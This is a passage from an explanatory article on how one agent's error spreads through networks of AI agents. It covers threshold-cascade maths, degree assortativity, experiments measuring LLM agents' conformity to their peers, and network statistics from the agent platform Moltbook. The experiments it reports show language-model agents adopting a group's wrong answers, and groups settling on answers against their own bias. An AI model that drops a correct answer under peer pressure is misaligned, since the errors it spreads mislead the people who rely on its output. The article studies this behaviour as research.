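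An error that reaches a three-contact agent can spread along the agent's other two links, so the average convert produces $2 \times (1+r)/2 = 1+r$ new vulnerable converts. In a very large network, the error can therefore spread globally if and only if $r$ is above zero.

To find how often it happens, let $u$ be the chance that a link from a three-contact agent is a dead end, meaning that the error converts only a limited number of agents beyond it. Either the link leads to a four-contact agent, or it leads to a three-contact agent whose two onward links are both dead ends:

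$$u = \frac{1-r}{2} + \frac{1+r}{2}\,u^2.$$

The solutions are $u = 1$ and $u = (1-r)/(1+r)$, and the second applies when $r$ is positive. At $r$ = 0.2, $u$ = 0.8/1.2 = 2/3, which gives the rest:

- A three-contact agent is in the vulnerable cluster unless all three of its links are dead ends, so it is in the cluster with probability $1-(2/3)^3 = 19/27$, or about 70%. The cluster therefore holds 4/7 × 19/27 ≈ 40% of all agents.
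- A link from a four-contact agent is a dead end with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × (2/3)² = 7/9. A four-contact seed starts a global cascade with probability $1-(7/9)^4$, or about 63%.
- A seed chosen at random starts one with probability 4/7 × 0.704 + 3/7 × 0.634 ≈ 67%.

For the final size, Dodds and Payne used a method that Gleeson had published a year earlier in *Cascades on correlated and modular random networks* (2008). Instead of following the error outwards from a seed, it looks at one agent that has not yet adopted and asks how likely each of its contacts is to have done so. Let $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ be that probability for the contacts of a three-contact and a four-contact agent. A three-contact neighbour has adopted if at least one of its two other contacts has, and a four-contact neighbour if at least two of its three others have. In the long run,

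$$\theta_3 = \tfrac{1+r}{2}\,\theta_3(2-\theta_3) + \tfrac{1-r}{2}\,\theta_4^2(3-2\theta_4),$$

$$\theta_4 = \tfrac{1-r}{2}\,\theta_3(2-\theta_3) + \tfrac{1+r}{2}\,\theta_4^2(3-2\theta_4).$$

At $r$ = 0.2, starting from small values and applying these equations repeatedly pushes both probabilities up to 1, so the cascade reaches everyone. Doing the same for other values of $r$ gives:

| $r$ | Agents in the vulnerable cluster | Chance that a random seed starts a global cascade | Agents reached if it does |
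|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 0% | 0% | no global cascade |
| 0.1 | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 65% | 58% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Dodds and Payne checked the theory by simulating networks of 98,000 agents, trying every agent as the seed, and found excellent agreement.

### Likelier to start, less likely to reach everyone

At moderate values of $r$, assortativity helps the error spread because vulnerable agents are linked to each other but still have enough links to four-contact agents to persuade them too. The chance of a global cascade peaks at about 82% near $r$ = 0.47. At higher $r$ it falls, because four-contact agents increasingly link only to each other, and an error that starts among them doesn't spread.

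At an $r$ of about 0.775, the final size drops abruptly from the whole network to roughly 68%, because too few four-contact agents have two adopters among their contacts. At $r$ = 1 the network splits into two separate parts, and an error that starts among the three-contact agents stops at 4/7 of the population.

As $r$ increases, the chance that one mistake converts every agent rises from zero in a neutral network to 82%, falls to about 73%, and returns to zero once $r$ passes 0.775. Strong assortativity prevents a wrong consensus in this example, but not necessarily a wrong output, since 4/7 of the agents is enough to win a majority vote.

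An average over all runs would hide much of this. At $r$ = 0.2, the average reach is 67% of the network because two thirds of runs convert everyone and the rest convert almost nobody. Dodds and Payne recommend reporting the chance of a cascade and its size separately for this reason.

The effect also requires everyone's threshold to be above 1/4 and no higher than 1/3, a narrow range in which one contact can convert some agents but not others. If the threshold were 1/4 or lower, every agent would be vulnerable and one mistake would convert the whole network at any $r$ below 1. If it were above 1/3, no agent would be vulnerable and one mistake would not spread at any $r$.

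### How general is the result?

Newman found the same trade-off in 2002 for connectivity alone, which is equivalent to making every agent vulnerable. In networks of 100,000 nodes, a giant connected component appeared at lower average degrees when mixing was assortative, but once links were plentiful, it was smaller than in neutral or disassortative networks. Newman suggested that the well-connected core of an assortative network could act as a "reservoir" where a disease persists without reaching most of the population. Such a core is also hard to break up, since destroying a giant component of similar size required removing about five to ten times as many high-degree nodes in the assortative network.

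Different agents form the core in the two models. If one adopting contact converts anyone with the same probability, as in a simple disease model, hubs are the best spreaders because they can pass the error to the most contacts. In the network of three- and four-contact agents, that probability must exceed 40% for global spreading at $r$ = 0, but only 33% at $r$ = 1, where the four-contact agents can sustain the spread alone. Under a threshold rule, the agents with few contacts form the core. So knowing that a group of AI agents is assortative isn't enough to tell which of them would carry an error.

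In *Information cascades on degree-correlated random networks*, Payne, Dodds and Eppstein (2009) tested the threshold rule on less artificial networks, each with 10,000 agents and a natural spread of degrees. They counted a cascade as global if it reached 1% of the agents. For thresholds up to 0.25, raising $r$ widened the range of average degrees at which global cascades occurred. These cascades were rare in dense assortative networks but usually covered the entire network. The drop in final size is therefore less general than the increase in the chance of a cascade.

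At a threshold of 0.33 and an average of two contacts, cascades occurred when $r$ was strongly positive or strongly negative, but not in between. Payne and colleagues explained that in strongly disassortative networks, agents with one contact link to hubs. This leaves the agents with two and three contacts, all of them vulnerable, to link to each other in alternating chains. In neutral networks, hubs interrupt these chains. The pattern appeared only in sparse networks, but many agent designs are sparse and strongly disassortative.

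Wu, Fennell and colleagues (2018) propose a better measure than $r$ for this purpose in *Degree Correlations Amplify the Growth of Cascades in Networks*. It is mathematically the same as Newman's coefficient for attributes, with "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" as the two kinds of agent. They count agents with a single contact as not vulnerable, because such an agent has no one else to pass an error to. As this measure rises, global cascades become possible at higher thresholds, without the reversal that appears when $r$ is used. In Dodds and Payne's example the measure happens to equal $r$, which is why the results for $r$ are so clear there.

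AI agents' thresholds may have little to do with their degree. If some agents defer to any colleague because of their model or instructions, an error can spread along the links between those agents. Degree assortativity wouldn't show how closely they are linked to each other unless deference happened to correlate with degree.

These formulas also leave out the clustering and communities found in real networks. Wu and colleagues simulated cascades on six real networks, including samples from Facebook and physics coauthorship, and found smaller cascades than the theory predicted. When they rewired the networks to remove clustering and communities while preserving how degrees mix, the predictions became accurate, which suggests that clustering and communities had been limiting the cascades.

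### What changes in small groups?

The boundary at $r$ = 0 is sharp only in an infinitely large network. With 9,800 agents, Dodds and Payne saw global spreading at values of $r$ down to −0.07. At that value, each convert produces 0.93 new ones on average, but a cascade can still by chance grow large enough to convert agents that need two adopters.

The original seven-agent tree is small enough to check each starting point by hand. Links are two-way, every agent has a threshold of 0.4, and agents that adopt a mistake don't change back. In this tree, where $r$ is −0.86, a mistake spreads only if it starts with one of the two middle agents. It reaches four agents in total and then stops, because the other middle agent sees only one adopter among its three contacts.

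After the swap, which raised $r$ to −0.45 without changing any agent's degree, more of the seven starting points spread the error. Four now convert at least one other agent, but two of those convert only one, and no starting point reaches more than four agents in total. The average reach, counting the seed, rises only from 1.9 agents to 2.

A small team may also stop talking before a cascade finishes. *Decelerated spreading in degree-correlated networks* (2009) reports that correlations between the degrees of linked agents slow spreading under Watts's rule. In a discussion limited to ten rounds, a slower cascade could reach fewer agents than a faster one, even if it would eventually have reached everyone.

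*Exact solutions for social and biological contagion models* (Payne, Harris and Dodds, 2011) extended the single-seed theory to networks with both one-way and two-way links. When links run one way, an agent's in-degree determines whether one contact can make it adopt the error, and its out-degree determines how many others it can affect. A path of vulnerable agents needs agents with low in-degree to send to other agents with low in-degree. The correlation between in-degrees is therefore the most relevant version of $r$, although out-degrees also affect how fast the error grows.

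### Why does assortativity hinder consensus in the other model?

Mutlu and Garibay's finding in *Effects of Assortativity on Consensus Formation with Heterogeneous Agents* does not contradict any of this, because they studied a different question. In their simulation, thresholds are so high that no agent switches unless at least nine of its 17 contacts disagree with it, so a lone error cannot spread at any $r$. The seed agent drops the error unless its threshold is 1, in which case it remains the only agent holding it.

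With thresholds this high, an error needs many seeds to spread. Gleeson's method can estimate how many if agents never change back. *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations* (Melnik, Porter and colleagues, 2012) restates the method using a response function, the probability that an agent with $k$ contacts adopts when $m$ of them have adopted. Suppose every agent in a very large network reads 17 others and adopts the error once nine of them have. Adapted to one-way links, the method estimates that the error must start in about 28% of agents, chosen at random, to spread to nearly everyone. If it starts in fewer, it spreads somewhat and then stops.

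With lower thresholds, starting from a share of the population instead of a single seed also raises the odds of a cascade. Payne and colleagues showed that Gleeson's condition for a small share of seeds to start a cascade is equivalent to the condition for a single seed. But even a tiny share of a very large network contains many agents, and some are bound to be in or next to the vulnerable cluster. In the example with three and four contacts at $r$ = 0.2, one seed starts a cascade 67% of the time, while a small share of seeds is certain to start one.

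Melnik and colleagues note that the method requires that an agent never become less likely to adopt as more of its contacts do. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) adds that adoption must be irreversible. Mutlu and Garibay's agents can switch back, which breaks this second condition and can reverse the outcome. Suppose 30% of agents start with the error, and everyone reads 17 others and adopts the error if at least half of them hold it. If adoption is permanent, 30% is above the tipping point and the error eventually reaches everyone. If agents can switch back and all update at once, each joins the majority of its contacts, so only about 4% hold the error after one round and almost nobody does after two.

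Degree also plays a different role in the two models. In Dodds and Payne's network, it determines who is vulnerable. In the consensus simulation, every agent reads the same number of agents, and hubs differ only in how many others read them. Suppose we trace which agents one agent reads, which agents those read, and so on. If the trail never reached the same agent twice, and thresholds did not depend on degree, every branch would look alike regardless of out-degrees, and $r$ could not affect the result.

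In a network of 1,000 agents, following links outward from one agent must reach some agents more than once within three steps, since 17³ is 4,913. The effect Mutlu and Garibay found must therefore come from shared sources and loops, such as hubs reading each other. Dodds and Payne's theory leaves out loops, so neither result could have been predicted from the other.

The two models also measure different outcomes, the reach of a cascade in one and consensus in the other. The direction of the effect therefore depends on where the error starts, who can be tipped and what counts as failure:

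| Starting point | Thresholds and rule | Effect of raising $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| One error | No agent is vulnerable | None; the error does not spread |
| One error | Every agent is vulnerable | None, until the network splits into separate parts |
| One error, $r$ near zero | Only low-degree agents are vulnerable; no switching back | A global cascade becomes possible, then likelier |
| One error, $r$ already high | Same | The cascade may stop short of the whole network, and random seeds may start it less often |
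| One error, sparse network, $r$ strongly negative | Threshold about 1/3; no switching back | Cascades stop as $r$ approaches zero, then return when it is strongly positive |
| Both opinions common, 1,000 agents | Thresholds of 0.5 or more; switching back allowed | Consensus becomes less likely, whether right or wrong |

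## Do AI agents follow their neighbours as threshold models assume?

Dodds and Payne's cascade theory assumes that an agent always adopts an error once a fixed fraction of its contacts hold it. Researchers can test this assumption on language-model agents by describing an agent's contacts in a prompt, asking the model the same question hundreds of times and counting how often it adopts their claim. In most of these tests, agents follow their contacts. But the fraction needed depends on the number of contacts and on the claim, and near that fraction the same agent sometimes adopts the claim and sometimes doesn't.

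### Measuring one agent's response

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how agents respond to their peers. Baumann and Starnini tell Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights first released in 2023, that it is a social media user trying to maximize engagement. They then show it a post, state that $m$ of the $k$ peers it follows support the post, and ask for a yes or no on resharing it. The agent has no memory of earlier decisions and cannot read its peers' reasons.

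The four posts are one-sentence political slogans: that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun. Baumann and Starnini tried 147 values of $k$ between 1 and 155 and queried the model 200 times for each pair of $m$ and $k$, which took about two million queries per post. The response function $f(m,k)$ is the share of yes answers, and its standard error is at most 0.035.

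This measures willingness to pass on a slogan, not belief in it. Xie and colleagues counted an agent as adopting a claim only if its own work relied on the claim, and an agent that reshares a post to gain attention may not meet that standard. The method also introduces a small distortion, because the software tossed a coin when the model declined to take a position five times in a row. This would pull $f$ towards 0.5 for any post that often triggers refusals.

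### Neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number

Under Watts's rule, $f(m,k)$ would jump from 0 to 1 at the same fraction $m/k$ for every $k$. If agents counted heads instead, it would jump at the same $m$. Baumann and Starnini found neither pattern. The table gives the point at which sharing becomes likelier than not, with ranges that cover the four posts:

| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
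|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 |

An agent with 152 contacts has 7.6 times as many as an agent with 20, but needs only about two and a half times as many sharers among them to share a post itself. The same fraction of sharers can therefore lead to very different decisions. If 2 of an agent's 10 contacts have shared a post, the agent shares it with a probability of at most 0.01, but if 20 of 100 have, the probability is between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

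A lone error is therefore still more likely to tip an agent with few contacts, as in Watts's model, but an error that is already common can tip well-connected agents more easily. If a random 15% of agents already share a post, an agent with 152 contacts sees about 23 sharers, more than it needs to share the post itself, while an agent with 20 contacts sees about three, which is too few. Links between low-degree agents would therefore matter most for an error that starts with one agent, while links between hubs might matter more for one that is already common.

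For agents with only two or three contacts, the post makes a large difference:

| Post | $f(1,2)$: one of two contacts has shared | $f(1,3)$: one of three has shared |
|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Stop migration | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Defund the police | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Only the gun post makes agents of both kinds vulnerable most of the time. Baumann and Starnini did not test rewordings, so the phrasing of that one sentence could be the cause.

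Evidence from much newer models also counts against a pure fraction rule. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked a particular alternative. Because the other participants always agreed unanimously, a fraction rule predicts the same response to one participant as to ten. When the alternative was a word the model sometimes produced on its own, that word's share of the answers rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. The increase had almost levelled off by five participants.

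### More than one chance to say yes

In Baumann and Starnini's simulated networks, an agent decides again each time another of its contacts shares the post. Once it has shared, it cannot take the post back. The chance that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr),$$

where the product is the chance that it declined every time. Suppose $f$ is only 0.1 at each of the first five exposures. After all five, the agent has shared with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%, although each single decision was very likely to be a no.

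Baumann and Starnini showed that this process is equivalent to one in which each agent draws a hidden threshold at the start and shares as soon as $m$ reaches it. A thousand copies of one model with the same prompt can therefore spread a post as a population with different thresholds would. The variation comes from randomness in the model's answers, not from lasting differences between agents.

This heterogeneity differs from that in Mutlu and Garibay's consensus simulation, where a stubborn agent stays stubborn for the whole run. The equivalence also depends on sharing being permanent. If agents could later stop sharing the post, each decision would be a new draw, and no fixed threshold would describe an agent.

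The developer decides how many chances an agent gets to adopt an error. If agents reconsider their answers every round, one could see the same error from the same neighbour ten times, whereas Baumann and Starnini's agents decide again only after a new contact shares.

### Why one average curve mispredicts cascades

Baumann and Starnini then ran whole networks of 1,000 agents, querying the model for every decision. Two kinds of network linked random pairs of agents, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, a Barabási–Albert network, each new agent linked to three existing ones and favoured those with many links, so hubs formed. A random share of the agents started with the post.

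For a post to reach at least half of the agents in the networks with hubs, between 5.6% and 14.7% of them had to start with it, depending on the post. In the random networks with five contacts on average, the range was 5.9% to 20.6%. Simulations that replaced each query with a random draw from $f$ gave nearly the same results, though the real agents spread the post about the police slightly earlier than predicted.

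The predictions were much worse when every agent was given the same response curve, averaged over all the degrees in the network. In the networks with hubs, 71% of agents had three to five contacts. Only 11% had ten or more, but these agents covered so many different degrees that they made up 94% of the average. Because highly connected agents need a smaller fraction of sharers among their contacts, the averaged curve made ordinary agents seem far too easy to persuade. With that curve, 1% of agents or fewer were predicted to be enough to set off a global cascade, compared with 4% to 13% when the curves were specific to each degree.

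For the gun post on the sparsest networks, the average instead underestimated sharing. It gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 0.45 chance of sharing, when the measured chance was 0.82. It failed to predict a cascade that grew from under 2% of agents to about 73%. No general correction factor can fix this, because the direction of the error depends on the post.

A response curve measured in one large group can also mislead. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response they had measured at 155 contacts. The post took off in every network from a starting share of 0.5% when they applied the curve by fraction of contacts, but hardly spread at all when they applied it by count. Anyone who tests a model in a big group chat and uses the result to predict what a sparsely connected team will do could run into the same problem.

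The simulations on these networks don't test the effect of assortativity. The average $r$ was 0 in the random networks and −0.08 in those with hubs, and the two kinds differ far more in how unequal their degrees are. Because $f$ depends only on $m$ and $k$, a researcher could test assortativity by rewiring the networks without changing any degrees, then rerunning the simulations with the measured responses instead of querying the model again.

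### How assortative must a network be for one post to spread?

The following small example uses the measured responses of Mistral 7B in the theory of cascades on correlated networks to suggest what that test might find. Neither Baumann and Starnini nor Dodds and Payne made this calculation.

Suppose a very large network has agents with either three or ten contacts. Half of all link ends belong to each type, so about 77% of the agents have three contacts. One agent starts with the post. Assume ten-contact agents ignore a single sharer, which fits the measured probability of at most 0.01 that an agent shares when two of its ten contacts have. Let $b = f(1,3)$ be the chance that a three-contact agent shares after one of its contacts does.

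In Dodds and Payne's example, where each type also had half of all link ends, a three-contact agent that adopted an error passed it on to $1+r$ others on average. Here each of those others shares the error with probability $b$, so the average falls to $b(1+r)$. A single seed can therefore start a global cascade only if $b(1+r) > 1$.

For the gun post, $b$ = 0.82, so it can spread from a single seed only if $r$ exceeds $1/0.82 - 1$, or about 0.22, which is below Newman's value for physics coauthors. For the other three posts, $b$ is at most 0.23. Even at $r$ = 1, each sharer would produce at most 0.46 new sharers, so no amount of assortativity would let any of them spread from a single seed.

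Dodds and Payne's example corresponds to $b$ = 1, where any $r$ above zero was enough. The less likely agents are to pass the post on, the more assortative the network has to be. At $b$ = 0.7, $r$ must exceed 0.43, and at $b$ = 0.5 or below no value of $r$ is enough. Assortativity can join the vulnerable agents into a cluster, but it cannot help if too few of them pass the post on.

A network past this boundary produces a cascade only some of the time. Dodds and Payne's dead-end argument still applies if the chance that a link leads to a new convert is $b(1+r)/2$ instead of $(1+r)/2$. For the gun post, a three-contact seed would start a global cascade about 33% of the time at $r$ = 0.3 and about 75% of the time at $r$ = 0.5.

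The assumption about ten-contact agents slightly affects the boundary. If one in a hundred of them shared after a single exposure, the boundary for the gun post would fall from 0.22 to about 0.19, because each agent that shared could pass the post to nine more contacts.

### Thresholds differ between models and between answers

Most of the figures so far come from one small model. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compared two models from 2024. The prompt includes the agent's previous yes or no answer and the percentage of its ten peers that disagree, and the agent then gives a final answer. For both models, the chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve as more peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it was likely to switch, while GPT-4o-mini needed about 40% to 50%.

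The threshold also depended on the direction of the switch. On questions about attitudes, Gemini was more likely than not to switch from yes to no once 63% of its peers disagreed, but switching from no to yes took 93%. On questions about values, switching from yes to no took more disagreement (85%) than switching from no to yes (63%). So no single threshold describes these agents on every question, or even in both directions on the same question.

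Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also put 100 Gemini agents on ten different networks and asked whether their feeling towards green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. On this question, the threshold for switching from yes to no was 55%, while the threshold for switching from no to yes was 95%. When 80% of the agents started with no, all ten networks reached consensus in every run, usually within about five rounds. When 80% started with yes, the fully connected group never reached consensus.

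The thresholds can explain the difference. In a fully connected group, about 80% of each minority member's contacts disagree with it, which is more than enough to turn a yes into a no but not enough to turn a no into a yes. Network structure mattered only when the majority said yes. In that case, agents on a lattice, linked to their nearest neighbours, still reached consensus every time. All agents in a given network had the same number of contacts, so $r$ was undefined and cannot explain these results.

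De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found a formula that fits many models. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), they had agents choose between two arbitrary labels after seeing everyone else's current choice. If $s$ is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, the chance of choosing the first is approximately

$$P(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta s)\right].$$

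The majority force, $\beta$, measures how strictly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta$ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high $\beta$ it always joins the larger side. For most models $\beta$ fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain size the group could no longer agree in a reasonable time. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2024), put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all models from 2023 or 2024.

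Baumann and Starnini consider their results consistent with this, but the match is only partial. If $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1, the chance of choosing an option with 20% support rises from about 3% to 23%. That resembles Baumann and Starnini's well-connected agents, which share at low fractions. But the chance of choosing an option with 80% support falls from 97% to 77%, and the halfway point stays at 50% in groups of every size. In Baumann and Starnini's data, the halfway point drops to about 10%.

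One possible reason is that contacts who do not hold the first label in the two-label experiment openly hold the second, whereas a contact who has not shared a post is just silent. If so, an error that colleagues leave unmentioned may need far fewer supporters to spread than one they contradict.

Real questions, unlike arbitrary labels, often come with a built-in preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a bias $h$ to the formula:

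$$P(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\bigl(\beta(s + h)\bigr)\right].$$

The halfway point now lies at $s = -h$, where a fraction $(1-h)/2$ of the group supports the first option. With $h = 0.4$, an agent is more likely than not to choose its preferred option once 30% of the others hold it, but the rival option needs 70%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured this kind of asymmetry.

If the majority force is strong and the bias is weak, a group that starts on the wrong side of its own preference can stay there. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, this requires $\beta$ above 1 and a bias smaller than

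$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - 1/\beta} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - 1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta$ = 2, for example, $h_c$ is about 0.27. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, more than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always came to favour gender self-identification over biological sex classification, but almost all groups that started with 90% favouring biological sex classification continued to favour it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewable energy, because the bias towards it was too strong.

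### When contacts give their reasons

Agents in a working team usually read arguments as well as totals. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, had groups of 32 agents exchange short messages, each with an answer and one reason for it, over eight rounds. The agents answered maths problems with two possible answers or reacted to political statements. Some links were friendly and others unfriendly, and each agent received messages from the two kinds separately. The study covered more than 10,000 groups, and El and colleagues fitted a formula to the opinion changes in some of them. With friendly links only, it reduces to

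$$P(s_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-\left(\beta\sum_j s_j + g_i\right)\right]},$$

where $s_j$ is 1 or −1 depending on which answer contact $j$ gives, and $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning.

The formula adds up the contacts' opinions without dividing by the number of contacts, so only the margin between the two sides matters, not the fraction or number of supporters. A split of 6 to 4 has the same effect as one of 51 to 49. The full version predicted agents' next opinions with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, compared with 50% for assuming that nobody changes. However, El and colleagues compared it with models that ignored contacts or used the whole group's average opinion, not with one that used the fraction of each agent's own contacts holding each opinion. The good fit is therefore not strong evidence that agents respond to margins rather than fractions.

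In most of the study's settings, agents that never changed sides were the most common, followed by agents that changed sides more than twice. A theory of cascades in which agents never switch back describes the second group poorly.

Right answers also had some advantage over wrong ones. On the maths problems, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, for all four main models. The fitted weights suggest that this advantage is modest. A friendly contact's total weight (the weight of any contact plus the extra weight of a friendly one) was about 11% to 17% higher when its answer was right than when it was wrong, so two wrong contacts would still easily outweigh one right one. These four models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but the formula also worked on mixed groups of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

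An agent's position in the network may influence a group's conclusion less than classical models suggest. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 80-round discussions among 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. They compared the results with the DeGroot model, in which agents repeatedly average their contacts' opinions and the most central agents influence the final answer most.

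The model was good at predicting how fast the agents converged, but it picked the right final category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups discussing Bitcoin often ended up against it even when most agents had started in favour. In these groups, the network's structure affected how quickly agents agreed, while the topic and the language model's own bias largely determined what they agreed on.

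### Plausible errors and obvious ones

An error also has to be believable to spread. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, even ten participants who all chose the same word had almost no effect when that word was far in meaning from the model's preferred word. When the word was one the model had never produced but meant nearly the same thing, the shift was 30 points. For words the model sometimes chose itself, the shift with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current models therefore differ a lot in how readily they conform.

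Studies disagree on whether models follow a majority that is plainly wrong. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B almost always answered a perceptual question correctly despite a unanimous wrong majority. The gpt-oss model began to conform only when the prompt named the psychology experiment that the test imitated. Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) describes a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models answered visual questions perfectly when alone but often adopted a group's wrong answer, especially if the prompt described the group's members as scientists or judges.

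In the example with three- and ten-contact agents, an error that a model almost never repeats has a $b$ close to zero, so a single seed cannot spread it at any $r$. Assortativity is more likely to matter for mistakes the model could have made itself. But these experiments do not measure $b$ for such mistakes in current models. The 22-point shift comes from a prompt with only one other participant, whereas $b$ also depends on two contacts who have not adopted the claim.

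## Are the networks that AI agents use and form assortative?

How assortativity affects agreement and the spread of errors depends on the sign of $r$. Most of the measurements for AI agents come from Moltbook, a social platform for agents, and from an experiment in which language models chose whom to link to. Every reported value is negative when links represent replies or chosen contacts. A few hubs can make $r$ negative by themselves, so these values don't show that agents prefer contacts whose number of links differs from their own.

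### Reply networks on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents post in topic-based communities and comment on each other's posts. Humans are only supposed to watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days and links two agents if one replied to a post or comment by the other. The network had 5,981 agents and 70,145 directed links, and its $r$ was −0.210.

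Three other papers used later data. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted replies in the same way as Holtz. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) counted only comments made directly on posts, and also built a second network linking agents that posted in the same community.

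| Study | Data up to | What a link means | Agents | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | Reply to a post or comment | 5,981 | −0.210 |
| Hou and Ji | 2 February | Reply to a post or comment | 17,417 | Negative (shown in a chart) |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | Reply to a post or comment | 22,021 | −0.185 |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | Comment on a post | 14,067 | −0.094 |
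| Price and colleagues | 8 February | Posts in the same community | 10,191 | +0.812 |

The positive value probably comes from the counting effect that Newman suggested for coauthors, since most of the posting agents posted in one general community, which linked them all to each other. Two agents that post in the same community may never read each other, so a link in this network is weak evidence that one could pass an error to the other.

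Differences in data collection probably explain why Price and colleagues found a weaker negative value for comments than the others did for replies. They could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, which removed many links to agents whose posts were popular. They also had only 20,040 posts, whereas Li and colleagues had 122,438 from a shorter period. Their later end date matters less, since their comment network from before 4 February had nearly the same $r$, −0.086.

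Some human networks also have negative assortativity. The three human subreddits that Mutlu and Garibay measured had values from −0.04 to −0.11, close to the figure for Moltbook comments.

Reply networks are also an imperfect record of who reads whom. An agent that reads a post without replying leaves no link, and many of the hubs are prolific commenters rather than popular authors. In Price and colleagues' data, the agent that commented most widely had commented on posts by 3,473 different agents, while the most popular author had received comments from 423. A prolific commenter may see many agents' claims but have few readers itself.

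### Why hubs push $r$ below zero

In Li and colleagues' network, one agent had 16,879 links and another had 3,612. If the network's 209,504 links had joined agents at random in proportion to their degrees, these two would have shared about

$$\frac{16{,}879 \times 3{,}612}{2 \times 209{,}504} \approx 145$$

links. But the network has room for only two links between any pair, one in each direction. The hubs' other links have to go elsewhere, and most of the available agents have few links (the median was 5). So even random wiring gives a negative $r$ when a network has a few very large hubs.

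To find out how much of a negative $r$ comes from the degrees, researchers compare the network with random networks in which every agent keeps its degree. This comparison is called a degree-preserving null model. Han and colleagues' seven-agent tree is small enough to list every such network, treating links as two-way. There are 42:

| How the root and the two middle agents are linked | Networks | $r$ |
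|---|---|---|
| The root links to both middle agents, as in the original tree | 6 | −0.86 |
| The middle agents link to each other, and one links to the root | 24 | −0.45 |
| All three link to each other | 12 | −0.03 |

The average is −0.39, so the degrees alone account for a little under half of the tree's −0.86, and the particular wiring accounts for the rest. None of the 42 networks is assortative, so making this team assortative would require changing how many contacts someone has.

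Larger networks have too many alternatives with the same degrees to list, so researchers sample them by swapping links at random. Hou and Ji did this for Moltbook and found that $r$ was more negative in the real network than in the random versions. Unequal degrees therefore don't fully explain the disassortativity, and hubs link to low-degree agents more often than they would by chance.

The size of this difference is uncertain for two reasons. Hou and Ji don't say how many swaps they made, and too few would leave the random networks similar to the original. They also kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links fixed but calculated $r$ after merging each mutual pair of links into one. Swapping changes how many links are mutual, so the degrees used to calculate $r$ can change slightly. In Holtz's network, merging mutual pairs removes about 10% of the links.

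### Preference, platform or people?

A difference from the random networks still doesn't show that agents prefer contacts with a different number of links, because Moltbook's software also influences who meets whom. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running OpenClaw, which by default download a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and follow its steps, including checking the feed and perhaps commenting. If the feed shows newcomers the most popular posts, it will link low-degree agents to hubs whatever the agents prefer.

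Spam could have the same effect. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. An account that pastes one message under thousands of posts becomes a hub, and most of its contacts will have few links.

Humans set up the agents on Moltbook, write their prompts and verify each account by email and with a post on X. Price and colleagues warn that no one can tell from public data whether an agent, a person or a simple script controls an account. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid system for similar reasons.

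All the values of $r$ above come from the platform's first two weeks, when activity was growing fast, so they may not describe a settled community of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed the platform until 9 March. By then, 92.7% of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped, and a redesign of the checklist had halved the number of daily posts.

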